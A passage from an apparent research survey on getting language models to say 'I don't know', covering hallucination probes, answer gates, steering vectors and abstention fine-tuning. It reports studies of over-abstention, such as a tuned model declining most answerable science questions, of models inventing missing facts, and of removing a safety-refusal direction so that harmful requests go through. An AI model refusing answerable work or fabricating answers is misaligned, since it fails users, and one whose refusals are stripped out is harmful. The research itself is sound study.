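where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. With $\lambda=0.5$ the AUROC was 0.890, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, and the judge preferred the altered model 52.8% of the time. The penalty thus kept nearly all of the improvement in detection without measurable harm to the writing.

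### Comparison with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among sampled answers, is the usual rival for this job, and it needs no labelled examples. The system groups the samples that mean the same thing and computes

$$H=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Ten samples that split into groups of five, three and two give an entropy of 1.03. Ten that all agree give 0 even if they are all wrong, so semantic entropy misses confident errors of this kind.

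To apply semantic entropy to long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the response just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and had GPT-4.1 judge which ones meant the same thing. On Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy separated true from false entities with an AUROC of 0.71. The plain probe reached 0.87, and the probe with adapters reached 0.90.

Part of this gap may come from how they adapted semantic entropy. Ten continuations of a half-finished biography can differ because there are several true things to write next, and semantic entropy counts that variety as uncertainty. The probe also had the advantage of training on about 25,000 labelled responses. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, found that a probe on a single response performed comparably to methods that need many samples. So the evidence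 that probes need less compute is stronger than the evidence that they are much more accurate.

Asking the model takes even fewer resources. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether a sentence they had just written contained a hallucination. The replies had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long responses. The probes with adapters exceeded 0.96 on the trivia, but this test was made easier by keeping only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five.

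Trivia is easy to label, but probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long responses than probes trained on long responses, and more trivia did not close the gap. Probes trained on long responses scored under 0.05 lower on trivia than probes trained on trivia.

Obeso and colleagues ran each model's probe on text that other models had written, and the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the model's own text. They conclude that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that the models share. The probing model may have learned the facts itself, or models in general may represent certain kinds of detail as likely to be wrong. Either way, the result suggests that the probes' success depends little on the writing model's own uncertainty. The probes would still be useful for detecting errors, and an open model could check the output of a closed one.

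### Halting an answer partway

Obeso and colleagues used the probe as a gate on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The probe scores each token as the model writes. As soon as a score exceeds a threshold $t$, the system stops the model and returns an abstention such as "I don't know".

Lowering the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. The table compares no gate with a gate at $t=0.5$. The last three columns are calculated from the reported rates, and the counts are per 1,000 questions.

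| | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 9 | 70 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 116 | 454 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 26 | 193 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 33 | 473 | 0.07 |
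| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 31 | 651 | 0.05 |

The gate makes a real difference for Llama 3.3 70B. It withholds about one right answer for every four errors it prevents, or about 0.25 per error, whereas withholding answers at random would lose 0.39. Qwen's gate withholds only one right answer for every 21 errors it prevents, mostly because Qwen is nearly always wrong on these questions. Withholding Qwen's answers at random would lose 0.06 right answers per error prevented, hardly more than the gate's 0.05.

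The gate prevents at least 80% of the errors in every model, but it also withholds between 46% and 71% of the right answers. Even with the gate, Llama 3.3 70B is wrong on half of the questions it answers. Obeso and colleagues consider losing about half the correct answers impractical for real use.

Halting at the first alarm would work even worse for long answers. On long text, the better probes catch about 70% of false entities when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of true ones. If an entirely accurate answer contains 30 entities and false alarms are independent, it has only a $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, chance of finishing without being halted. It would be more sensible to use the same scores to mark doubtful details and leave the rest of the answer in place.

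### Interrupting a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives a gate much more to monitor. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that these models often express doubt in their working and then answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this using mathematics problems altered to have no solution. In one original problem, the model must evaluate an expression using the operation $a\otimes b=a^2/b$. The altered version defines $\otimes$ only as an operation on two nonzero numbers.

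The researchers told five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on 18% to 52% of 1,000 such problems. On another 17% to 29%, they invented the missing information, for instance by treating an undefined $\otimes$ as addition, and answered. On the remaining 31% to 54%, they kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after noticing the flaw.

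To find out whether the models had registered the problem, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed responses at many points and asked for an immediate answer. The models replied "I don't know" at least once on 53% to 85% of the problems where they had run out of tokens, and on 19% to 47% of those where they had invented an answer. These rates are generous because one "I don't know" among many interruptions is enough for a problem to count. Across all interruptions, the models replied "I don't know" only 6% to 37% of the time in responses with invented answers, compared with 70% to 87% in responses that went on to abstain correctly.

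When asked at these points why the problem was unanswerable, the models also correctly explained what was missing for 81% to 99% of the problems. But the question implies that something is wrong, so this only shows that the models can find the flaw when told to look for it. It doesn't show that they had already found it.

The activations provide more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues trained probes on the activations at individual tokens as models reasoned about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. To judge a new problem, they averaged the probe's estimates over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and, for most models, passed 80% by the end. Some of this rise probably comes from the visible text, because once a model has written that an operation is undefined, its activations will reflect those words.

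The monitor splits the model's reasoning into segments at words such as "wait" and checks the probe at the end of each segment. If the estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable exceeds a threshold, the system inserts an instruction into the reasoning. This tells the model that information may be missing, that it must not make assumptions, and that it must output "I don't know" if any step depends on something undefined. The system then ends the reasoning, so the model must respond.

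Unlike the SimpleQA gate, which replaces the answer outright, this method leaves the final decision to the model, so a false alarm need not discard an answer that the model has already worked out. The results below are for a test set of 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems from SUM, the collection of competition problems that also supplied the training data.

| | Abstains on unanswerable problems | Solves answerable problems |
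|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose by an average of 37 percentage points, while the share of answerable problems solved fell by 1.4 points. On a second set of simpler word problems, abstention rose by 16 points and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. In most of the new abstentions, the model also correctly identified what was missing. This is a much better trade-off than the SimpleQA gate's, but the tasks are not comparable, because a model can notice that a maths problem lacks a definition by working through it, whereas reasoning can't recover an obscure date the model never learned.

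The accuracy figures reflect only the correct answers lost to abstention, so they leave out false abstentions on solvable problems that the model would have got wrong anyway.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the probe, because the inserted instruction is itself strong. Liu and colleagues also tried inserting it whenever an interrupted model replied "I don't know", without using the activations. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention on SUM then reached 42%, compared with 74% with the probe, but for Qwen3-8B it reached 67%, compared with 75%. The instruction also matters, since ending Qwen3-8B's reasoning early without it raised invented answers from 17% to 30%.

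None of these comparisons inserts the instruction at a fixed point in every problem, which would test whether the probe is needed. That test is especially relevant because a plain instruction to abstain sometimes beat a probe gate in *Knowing When Not to Answer*.

### Checking the answer late or early

A gate on reasoning can also aim to catch wrong answers to solvable problems. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried this with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The test used synthetic logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

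Kirin trained a probe on the activations for everything up to the line with the final answer, and accepted only the answers the probe scored highest. When 70% of the answers were accepted, 92.6% of those were correct. Ranking the answers by surface features, such as length and token probabilities, gave 88.4%. On the 614 test answers, that is about 32 accepted errors instead of 50.

By that point, however, the model has often stated its conclusion. In an audit of 1,557 answers, 56% contained the correct result before the final line. The probe is therefore partly checking a finished argument. This check is still useful for deciding whether to show the answer to a user, but it is not evidence that the model's state reveals an error in advance.

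To test for that, Kirin trained another probe on only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out responses that had already stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. Much of this may reflect how hard the puzzle is. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the activations alone scored 0.683, while token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the number of proof steps, scored 0.681.

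Difficulty can't fully explain the probe's results, because the probe also did better than chance on pairs of answers to the same question. It scored the correct answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%, so the information was in the text as well as in the activations.

Kirin then compared the early probe with a stronger alternative, which uses how many of four complete answers agree, along with their length, the model's confidence and features of the question. Adding the early probe to this information did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain, either on the logic puzzles or on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The early probe's remaining advantage is that it gives an estimate after 48 tokens, before the system has generated four full answers.

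## The case for steering the model toward "I don't know"

A gate replaces the model's reply with a fixed message. Steering changes the activations before the model writes anything, so the model writes the abstention itself and can explain what is missing. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" More than one bill fits that description. The unmodified model confidently answered 1940. After the researchers added a vector to its activations, the model noted in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and replied, "Please specify which bill you are referring to."

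Nobody had retrained the model or written that reply for it. The evidence that steering causes abstention is strong. But to be useful, the vector must make the model abstain mostly on questions it should not answer, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the relevant directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

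$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a fixed direction, often called a feature, and $a_j(\mathbf{x})$ is how active it is. Training keeps nearly all the activities at zero, which tends to produce features that people can describe. Raising one feature's activity by $\alpha$ adds $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$ to the activations, which is a kind of steering.

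The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They scored each feature by the difference in how often it was active on the two groups, so a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.75. They selected the features with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, to avoid choosing features that worked only for, say, films.

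The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name features were more active on these.

To test whether the features affect abstention, they asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them, whatever the type of name, while adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly fewer. In one case, the model correctly declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer once the known-name feature was added.

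The researchers also tried ablation, which removes whatever part of the activations lies along a direction:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} .$$

In the earlier two-entry example, ablation would move the question at $(2.4,\,0.5)$ to $(0,\,0.5)$. Ferrando and colleagues got the same effect by editing the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction. The model then declined far fewer questions. Adding the direction produces abstention and removing it suppresses abstention, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

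These features were found in the base model, before any chat training, yet they also controlled whether the chat model abstained. This suggests that chat training builds on a distinction already present in the base model.

Adding the unknown-name feature changes the model's attention as well as its reply. Certain attention heads move facts from the tokens of a name to the position where the model predicts its answer. When the researchers added the feature, these heads attended less to the name, even if the model knew it. So when steering makes a model wrongly say that it doesn't know a fact, it may also have made that fact harder to retrieve.

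The intervention was very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 100 test questions were all about unknown names, so the results don't include a false-abstention rate. False abstentions do occur, since the steered model declined a question about a well-known basketball player.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, suggests how such features might affect whether a model answers. It traces a circuit in which, as Itai and colleagues summarise it, the model declines to answer by default. Features for known entities suppress that default, and the model answers. If these features become active when the model lacks the fact it needs, it makes something up. Lindsey and colleagues induced both refusals and hallucinations by intervening on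 the circuit. If this account is right, we could steer a model toward abstention by either strengthening the default or weakening the features that suppress it.

### Turning a model's confidence up and down

A model can recognise a name and still be unsure of the fact it is asked about. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested whether a model's confidence in its answer affects its decision to abstain. The researchers gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

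In the first round, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. When it was allowed to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or wording. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

These are only correlations, so the researchers turned to steering. Steering requires access to the activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The steering vector was the difference between the groups' average activations. At its strongest, it was only 6% as long as the residual stream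 vector, a far gentler intervention than Ferrando and colleagues'.

On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest toward high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The table combines these rates with the reported accuracy to give counts per 100 questions.

| | Strongest push toward low confidence | Strongest push toward high confidence |
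|---|---|---|
| Answered | 33.5 | 93.0 |
| Right | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Moving from the high-confidence setting to the low-confidence one removes about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones. This loses roughly one right answer for each error avoided, compared with 1.16 if answers were withheld at random. The vector strongly affects how often the model answers, but the answers withheld are only slightly more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random.

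Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% from changing how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. Much of the connection between confidence and abstention is therefore built into the measure. They also derived the vector from the model's preference for answering over abstaining. So the experiment is strong evidence that the vector controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents a separate sense of confidence on which abstention depends.

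*Role-Sensitive Neurons*, by Huang, Hsu and colleagues, similarly concludes that prompts assigning a model a role mostly change how willing it is to answer and leave its knowledge unchanged. When a role makes the model answer instead of hesitate, the paper traces the change to about 0.5% of the model's neurons.

Steering may still be a more dependable control than a prompt. Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a good one. But steering needs a similar search over layers and strengths.

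### A direction from 64 matched pairs

Itai and colleagues also looked at what happens to answerable questions. They derived separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge, and harmful requests. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, they used the matched pairs described earlier, which replace a real name with an invented one. For ambiguity, they took a clear question and either removed a detail, such as "2006" from "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?", or swapped in a name with several meanings. For harmful requests, they kept the form of the request and replaced the harmful task with a harmless one, such as drafting a weekly meal plan.

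Kimi K3, a large open model, wrote and checked the pairs. The researchers computed each direction from 64 pairs and kept another 128 pairs of each kind for testing. They then used the plain steering described earlier, adding $m$ times the unit direction at one layer at a time, with $m$ set to ±2, ±4, ±8, ±16 and ±32. For each setting they generated three responses per question, and another language model judged which were abstentions.

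In the middle layers, adding the direction with $m=16$ made Qwen3-4B abstain more on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. It could not increase refusals of harmful requests, since the unmodified model already refused them all. Subtracting the direction reduced warranted abstentions on all three kinds of prompt. In one example, the unmodified model said that the "Eco Tough-Guys", an invented baseball team, were not a recognised team, but with the direction subtracted it gave a date for their last no-hitter. The most effective layers were 17 to 20 of the model's 36.

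Adding the direction also raised the false-abstention rate for all three kinds of question, starting at moderate strengths, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. Plain steering adds a direction at the same strength for every question, which had also made Lavi and colleagues' models abstain on nearly all answerable questions.

Damage to the text also limits which strengths and layers can be used. When the researchers injected the vector into early layers, the model often began repeating itself. At $m=32$, more than 10% of responses collapsed in some settings, including at later layers. A vector that is too long overwhelms the rest of the residual stream, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues amplified circuit components by extreme factors. The usable range of strengths also differs between models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the differences between the averages were about a tenth as long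 as in Qwen3-4B, and the researchers used strengths of 0.25 to 8.

Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect on abstention, so the vector's direction matters, not just its length. Directions from unmatched sets of questions had smaller effects than those from matched pairs. This suggests that matching is worthwhile, although the test questions came from the same matching procedure and may have favoured the matched directions. The judge checked only for abstention, so the rates do not show whether steering made the remaining answers less accurate.

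### Steering only some questions

Adjusting the steering to each question should make false abstentions less common. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, argue that a fixed, hand-tuned strength often steers too little or too much. Their method, MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), optimises the steering direction and calibrates when and how strongly to steer. They claim a formal guarantee that MERA will either improve performance or abstain when it cannot make a confident correction.

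A simple rule illustrates how the strength can vary with the question. Let $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ be a unit vector that points toward states in which the model tends to make errors, and let $e(q)=\mathbf{x}(q)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ be a question's error score. The smallest change that keeps this score at or below a limit $\tau$ is

$$\mathbf{x}'(q)=\mathbf{x}(q)-\max\big(0,\;e(q)-\tau\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{w}} .$$

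With $\tau=2$, a question that scores 2.4 is steered by 0.4, and one that scores 1.2 is not steered. Calibrating this rule would mean trying several values of $\tau$ on questions with known answers and using one only if its improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If no value passes, it is safer not to steer. A guarantee based on calibration normally holds only for questions that resemble the calibration questions.

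MERA is mainly meant to correct wrong answers. Hedström and colleagues report that it does this better than existing steering methods and without making performance worse, but that result does not show how well selective steering gets a model to say "I don't know".

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tested that directly, mainly on LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. To find features associated with abstaining and with answering, they first built a set of multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. They made some questions unanswerable by changing the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right option. They used only the questions on which the unmodified model chose correctly, so the features reflect what the model does when it abstains or answers, not just the questions' labels.

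They added up the directions of three features that were more active when the model abstained, giving $\mathbf{v}_A$, and three that were more active when it answered, giving $\mathbf{v}_C$. Then they steered with

$$\mathbf{x}'(q)=\mathbf{x}(q)+g(q)\,\alpha\,(\mathbf{v}_A-\mathbf{v}_C),\qquad 0\le g(q)\le 1 .$$

The factor $g(q)$ depends on how strongly the question already activates the abstention features. The push ranges from little or none when activation is weak to nearly full strength when it is strong. The method changes the activations only while the model processes the prompt.

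The table gives results for LLaVA on UNK-VQA, a set of image questions, and for Qwen3.5-2B averaged over three sets of maths questions. The researchers used the SUM problems described earlier to find new features for the maths questions. The method in the third row withholds an answer when the model gave the answer's tokens low probability.

| | Image questions: answerable, right | Image questions: unanswerable, abstains | Maths: answerable, right | Maths: unanswerable, abstains |
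|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| Withholding low-probability answers | 32.1% | 42.4% | 68.9% | 84.9% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 69.2% | 88.2% |

On both tests, Dr. No raised abstention on unanswerable questions by about 17 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6.0 points on the image test, about one in six of the right answers, but by only 2.1 points on the maths test. Dr. No was far more selective than the method of Lavi and colleagues, which added the same vector to every question, though the models and tasks were different.

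The sparse features contributed little to the result on images. When Hasanov and colleagues applied their method to ordinary activations, without a sparse autoencoder, the model answered 33.1% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 45.2% of the unanswerable ones. The harmonic mean of the two rates, which they use to measure the balance, was 38.2, compared with 38.7 for the sparse features.

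Another benchmark, MM-UPD, shows how much the results depend on why a question is unanswerable. It pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and a model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second.

| | Unmodified model | Instruction to abstain | Best uncertainty method | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question does not fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
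| Options do not fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Right option is missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 30.2% |

Steering improved on the unmodified model in every case, but it was the best method only when the question did not fit the image. When the right option was missing, withholding low-probability answers worked much better than steering. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the question and image may still point to an answer then, and that the model has to detect that this answer is not among the options.

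Combining steering with the instruction raised the score to 55.5% when the options did not fit the question. But on UNK-VQA, the same combination left the model answering only 4.0% of answerable questions correctly. Steering also failed to help Qwen3.5-2B on MuSiQue, where the unmodified model balanced answering and abstaining better. In that dataset, the missing fact may become apparent only when the model tries to combine several passages, in which case features read from the prompt are a poor guide to when it should abstain.

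### Side effects on safety refusal

"I don't know" and "I can't help with that" are often worded similarly. If they also share a direction in the activations, steering the model along it to prevent made-up answers could make the model refuse harmless requests. Subtracting the direction to correct over-abstention could be worse, because it could make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

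Researchers usually measure the overlap with cosine similarity, the dot product of two unit vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests, taking each at its most effective layer. The cosine between the directions for ambiguity and harmful requests was 0.09. Two random vectors in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so these overlaps are small but larger than chance would typically produce.

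Steering with the direction for missing knowledge also changed how the model handled harmful and harmless requests, and steering with the safety direction changed how it handled missing knowledge. For example, the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unmodified model was unsure, but when they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who does not exist. Steering with the ambiguity direction did not change how the model handled harmful requests.

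Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap. They built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. Each set has a question about something that does not exist, a request for something harmful or private, and two answerable, harmless versions. They kept a set only if all six of their models declined the first two prompts and answered the other two.

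Three of the six were ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other three were versions that the researchers had trained further, first to decline questions beyond their knowledge and then to refuse unsafe requests. The cosine between the two refusal directions, at the layer where they were most similar, was 0.71 to 0.79 in the ordinary models and 0.70 to 0.75 in the retrained ones. So the overlap existed before the extra training, which slightly reduced it.

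Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the direction midway between them. This adds no information beyond the cosine $c$, because the component is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. Even for perpendicular directions, it would be 0.71. A separate test provides better evidence. A probe trained to detect safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The safety direction apparently captures more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

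In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan reached nearly the opposite conclusion by removing the safety direction and checking whether the model still abstained when it lacked knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the safety and abstention directions averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstentions for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If both behaviours depended on the same main direction, abstentions should have fallen sharply too.

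Removing the direction for missing knowledge had only a weak effect on abstention, so it was less informative. Yet a linear probe on the same activations was 100% accurate on new examples. The activations clearly distinguish these questions, but a single average difference may not capture everything that determines whether the model abstains.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement over cosines. Son and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Aaliyan's model, and found a cosine of 0.79 at the best layer, while the highest value at any layer in Aaliyan's study was 0.183. The model and the choice of layer are therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that the models actually declined and compared them with prompts that the models answered, so both of their directions must include whatever is common to declining. Their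 two kinds of prompt are also unusually similar. For example, a request for an invented person's phone number might raise privacy concerns as well as a lack of knowledge.

The difference between ablation and subtraction can explain why Itai and colleagues saw side effects and Aaliyan did not. Ablation removes only what is already present along a direction, while subtraction can push the activations far past zero. The safety direction and the direction for missing knowledge have a cosine of 0.19, so subtracting 16 units along the first also moves the activations about 3 units along the second, away from abstention. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, a push of only 2 to 4 units along the most effective direction could have a noticeable effect.

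Directions can also have similar side effects even when they are not closely aligned. According to Itai and colleagues, Joad and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for several kinds of refusal, including refusals of underspecified requests, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. Joad and colleagues attribute this similarity to a shared core of features.

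Some kinds of refusal may not have a single controlling direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) controlled safety refusal in two models with one direction. When they instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions together could not reliably control the refusals. Obeying an instruction to refuse is different from lacking knowledge, so this result does not settle how many directions abstention needs. But it is a reason to test a steering vector on each kind of refusal separately, with both harmful and harmless requests, before relying on it.

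## The case for training the model on its own knowledge boundary

Gates and steering both leave the model unchanged. A gate can keep a bad answer from the user, but the model still generates it, and steering works only while someone adds the vector. If Nguyen and colleagues are right that the fault lies in the model's decision to answer and not in its knowledge, it makes sense to train that decision.

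The hard part is making the training examples. Because the knowledge boundary differs between models, researchers must find out which questions each model should decline, either by checking its answers or by reading its activations.

### Teaching "I don't know" by example

The best-known recipe comes from *R-Tuning* (2023), which tests the model on questions with known answers and sorts them by whether the model answers correctly. It then fine-tunes the model to give the correct answer to the questions it got right and "I don't know" to those it got wrong. This was a variant in the original paper. The main method kept the correct answer as the target for every question and added a statement of how certain the model was. In later papers, "R-Tuning" usually refers to the "I don't know" version.

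The variant refused at a very high rate on sets of unanswerable questions, where ordinary fine-tuned models seldom refused. But a model that refused everything would also do well on such a test. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, show that the recipe can fail badly on answerable questions. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B using questions from Natural Questions (NQ), then tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The unmodified model had answered 81.7% of these correctly. The retrained one answered 10.3% correctly and abstained on 87.8%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 71 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones.

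### Why the tuned models abstain too much

One cause is label noise. If a model gets a question right half the time and a single answer decides the label, the question is equally likely to be labeled known or unknown. A paraphrase will receive the opposite label with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer. That is 50% here and under 10% at $p=0.95$. When the labels differ, training pushes the model to answer one version and decline the other, even though it processes them almost identically.

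*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes over-refusal partly to such "static" conflicts and partly to "dynamic" ones, which arise because the model's knowledge changes during training. The model may become able to answer a question whose training target is still "I don't know". Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this change can be large. When they used a different kind of training that rewarded only right answers, the share of NQ questions that Llama answered correctly rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, so labels made before training would have been wrong for many questions.

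Noise alone could push a model toward answering as easily as toward abstaining. But all the unknown questions share one target reply, which is much easier to learn than thousands of different answers. That probably leads the model to abstain in many doubtful cases.

The remedy in *Utilize the Flow* is to consider how certain the model's responses are when building the training set, and to run a rehearsal round of training first to see how the model's knowledge is likely to change.

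### Dropping the doubtful examples

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use activations to decide which examples to leave out. They first had a model answer 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and trained a logistic-regression probe to predict which ones it got right. The probe used the last layer's activations at the final token of the question. A question's signed distance from the probe's boundary is

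$$d(q)=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}(q)+b}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ come from training the probe. A positive distance predicts a right answer and a negative one predicts a wrong answer.

The researchers then measured this distance for the remaining training questions and kept only the 25% farthest from the probe's boundary on either side. If four questions lay at distances of 0.3, −0.4, 0.8 and −2, the method would keep only the last. For each question kept, the training target is the correct answer if the distance is positive and "I don't know" if it is negative. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the probe.

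To score the result, An and colleagues counted a question as known if the original model had answered it correctly. They calculated one F1 score for answering and another for abstaining, then took their harmonic mean, which the table gives out of 100. Only TriviaQA resembles the training data. SciQ contains science exam questions.

| | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: instruction to abstain | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
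| Llama 3 8B: R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B: probe labels, no filter | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B: probe labels and filter | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B: instruction to abstain | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B: R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B: probe labels, no filter | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B: probe labels and filter | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

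The full method beat R-Tuning on every dataset. For Llama, the gains were about 5 points on each of the three unfamiliar datasets and 2.7 on TriviaQA. For Qwen, they were 2.6 points on TriviaQA, 2.9 on NQ and less than one on the other two. Both models did much better on TriviaQA after training than with an instruction alone, but on NQ the instruction did at least as well as R-Tuning.

An and colleagues argue that the method works because the discarded questions fall in a "gray zone" where the model's own belief is ambiguous. Questions near the boundary do make worse training examples. For Qwen on TriviaQA, training on the quarter of the data farthest from the boundary gave a combined score of 77.6, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. An and colleagues also point out that the probe's AUROC was below 0.6 among the tenth of questions nearest the boundary,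 but this is weak evidence, because any probe does worst on the questions it scores near its threshold.

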